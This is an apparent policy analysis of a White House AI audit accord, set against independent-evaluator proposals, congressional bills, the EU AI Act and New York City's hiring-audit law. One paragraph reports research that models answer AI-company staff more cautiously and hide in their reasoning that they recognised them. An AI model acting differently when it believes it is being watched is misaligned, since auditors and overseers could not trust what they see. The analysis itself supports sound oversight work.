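| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
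| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have the board's independent committee meet and check whether the company is complying |

The White House used the word "aim" for the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no set date for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

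The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards, so an auditor that starts in December may have nothing to audit against. If it spends that time helping its client write the standards, it will later be judging its own work.

### What the accord leaves to each company

Each company chooses its own auditor and will presumably pay it. Pollution auditors in Gujarat worked on those terms when they reported false readings.

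Anthropic has said more than most companies about how it chooses evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which takes no payment, easily meets this standard. Accenture's contract with Anthropic averages at least $200 million a year, around 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole therefore hardly depends on Anthropic, though the partners who manage the Anthropic account may depend on it much more.

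Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organizations proposed a stricter test in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to use evaluators that have no other significant business with them, a condition Accenture would not meet. Some signatories work for evaluators that would gain from the letter's terms, including METR and Transluce, but the terms are still a useful list of what the accord omits.

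One of these is access. The letter asks for evaluators to see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and to talk to employees one on one. The accord does not specify any access. Anthropic has started to give a METR team access like an employee's, while OpenAI's current pilot offers less. Both companies could say they had kept their promise.

The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but for now each must write its own minimum standard. If that standard is weak, an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets it, much as PwC did for Facebook.

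The board committee will read the auditor's report, but the four commitments do not include publishing it or sending it to a regulator. The letter calls for publication after a time-limited redaction process, a direct line from the evaluators to the board, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

If the auditors report problems, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but nothing obliges the company to hold back a model in the meantime. Such an audit might help the company miss fewer harms, but it does little to stop the company from overriding the findings unless the board is willing to overrule the chief executive. At Meta that would mean overruling Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholders' votes.

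### Objections to the auditors

Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord's main gap is that it does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argues that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In her example, an audit firm agrees to a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong within it, and issues a favorable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and a review of each auditor's work by someone else.

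Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so these rules would bring it business, and accreditation would favor established firms over nonprofits such as METR. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, and the example of the narrow scope fits AI products well. In April 2025, an auditor who examined only OpenAI's controls on hacking could have given the company a clean report the same week it released a sycophantic chatbot.

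A market for such audits is already forming. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a standard examination by accountants of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of the agents. The combination makes sense because accountants know how to check whether a procedure was followed but may not know how to make an agent misbehave.

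Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. He also worries that auditors who have a badge and a desk will go to staff drinks on Friday, make friends and find it harder to criticize the company.

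These two concerns are hard to satisfy at once. Replacing the auditors every year or two would limit the friendships, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would be hard to arrange while qualified evaluators are scarce.

Embedded auditors may also see unusually good behavior from the models. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models act differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognized the person. An auditor using a staff account could therefore judge the product slightly too favorably and have no way to notice.

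### The case for starting with voluntary audits

After the signing, Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and would not be the last thing the companies did. The best argument for starting this way is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing. Most measures in the strongest bill now before Congress would take 18 months to come into force, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and Congress would have to pass the bill first.

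Voluntary audits could also show lawmakers what a good audit involves before they require one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is notoriously hard to design tests that measure what assessors want to know. A law passed now might lock in bad tests. The accord mentions that governments might later write its measures into law. Trump made a related argument, that outsiders would have trouble getting into models because the models are "very complex".

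California has tried to obtain this kind of evidence by law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The arrangement still relies heavily on the companies' knowledge, but a company that stops cooperating breaks the law.

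The argument from experience works only if people outside the company can see the results. If six boards each receive a confidential report, Congress will learn very little about auditing. The chemical industry's experience is also discouraging, because self-regulation there worked better where government inspectors were active, and no inspector checks on the accord.

The FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. Its original case against Facebook was partly about privacy promises the company had not kept. But Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

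### Private verifiers and government evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme with four assurance levels, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much it relies on the company's word. At the lowest level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, the auditor checks the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

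With such levels, a reader could tell a brief look from a thorough investigation. This would address Desai's complaint that two very different audits can count as the same thing. The levels do not determine who should require an audit or what happens after a bad one.

Licensing independent verification organizations would add a regulator to a private audit market. A government agency sets the goals and licenses private organizations to check whether companies meet them. In most versions, the company picks a verifier from the licensed list and pays it, and the agency can revoke the license of a verifier that is too lenient. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but it did little good without backchecks, so a licensing agency would need them too.

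Two bills in Congress rely on such organizations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would let the government block dangerous models.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to notify it of any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An unsafe car seat or a sycophantic chatbot would fall well short of that threshold.

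The draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. This safeguard is limited because a company could still pay the full fee for a harsh report and then hire a different evaluator the next year, as factories in Gujarat could.

The draft SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence, would avoid the problem by using the government's own evaluators. They would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

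The sponsors had published an outline in November. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself", which is nearly the opposite of Trump's view. The outline includes civil penalties and lets states pass stricter laws. It has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The text may still change.

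A government evaluator does not need the company's business and can report a finding to someone with the power to stop a launch. Boeing's engineers lacked such a channel to the FAA. But an AI regulator could have the FAA's problems too, including managers who side with the company and a shortage of engineers. It would have to recruit evaluators from the same small pool as everyone else, probably at lower salaries.

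### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, who tests a system depends on its use. The Act treats AI as high-risk in fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and for most of these uses the developer assesses its own system. The developer checks it against the Act's requirements, keeps technical records, signs a declaration and registers the system.

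Outside assessment is required in fewer cases. A developer of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, needs an outside assessor if it has not fully applied the official European standards. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device follows the rules for that product, which often already require outside assessment. The assessors, called notified bodies, are mostly private firms. National authorities approve and supervise them, but the developer usually chooses and pays its assessor.

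The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiations produced new dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models, including the outside tests in the code of practice, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

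Self-assessment under the Act has more force than Meta's questionnaire because authorities can demand the records, fine the developer and order a system off the market. A product team that knows this has a reason to assess its system carefully. That reason will be stronger if authorities check the records often, but there is no experience of this yet.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits of one kind of AI product since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

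The law even provides a formula. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects / share of the most-selected group that it selects

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has met its duty and may keep using the tool unless someone sues under other laws.

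So the city had settled several questions that the accord leaves open, including what standard applies, what counts as independent, and whether results must be published. Few employers published anything, though. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reported that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

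The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also easily avoid publishing them.

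The city did little to find out. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and received two in the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

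Job applicants cannot be expected to complain about a tool they do not know exists, and many other AI harms are also hidden from the people they affect. The accord's audits can work only if someone checks whether they happened and what they covered, without waiting for the public to notice a problem.

### Which audits reach a product feature

For the retailer's shopping chatbot, the designs differ as follows:

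| Design | Who picks the tester | Standard | What a bad result can lead to | Would it cover the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company's own | Attention from the board | No |
| Brundage and colleagues' levels | Mostly the company | The company's claims and outside standards | Whatever readers of the report decide | No, unless the retailer also develops frontier AI |
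| Verification organizations | Usually the company, from a licensed list | Set or approved by the government | A blocked release, under the two bills | No |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | The government | The government's | A blocked release | No |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | The developer, which usually tests its own system | The AI Act | Fines or removal from the market | No |
| New York City's law | The employer or vendor | A formula with no pass mark | Bad publicity, or a lawsuit under other laws | No, but it covers hiring tools |

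All of these measures leave the chatbot to the retailer's product team. The American proposals apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act as saying that it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models". A retailer that rents a model falls outside these rules. The accord does not cover Amazon's Rufus either, because Amazon did not sign it.

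An audit of the supplier's model would help the retailer a little. It might show that the model follows instructions and resists attacks, but it could not show that the catalogue lists an unsafe car seat as safe.

Only laws that depend on how AI is used apply to features. New York's law covers a hiring tool even if it is built on a very simple model, and the EU's high-risk rules cover credit scoring even by a small company. But lawmakers have to name each use in advance, and none have named shopping advice. In the EU, the retailer's main duty under the AI Act would be to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

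The signatories of the accord also launch their own features, such as Meta's Muse and the personality of ChatGPT. Their auditors could in principle examine any of these, but not all of them. If Meta conducts 30,000 product reviews a year, ten auditors each checking one launch a day for 220 days would cover 2,200, or about 7%.

They would do better to use a sample to test the review process. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that product teams leave an important risk off 5% of their questionnaires. An auditor who investigated 100 launches at random would find about five such omissions on average, and would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The auditor could then tell the board that the questionnaires are unreliable. About 1,495 other launches with the same fault would still go ahead unless the board changed the process. The auditor would have to talk to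 the engineers and try the features to find the omissions.

The standards that the companies write by the end of January will partly determine whether any auditor does this. The accord's list of dangers mostly covers hacking, weapons and loss of control. It also refers to "alignment", which a company could define to include a chatbot that flatters its users or an agent that reads their private messages. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most and do more to protect AI companies than the public.
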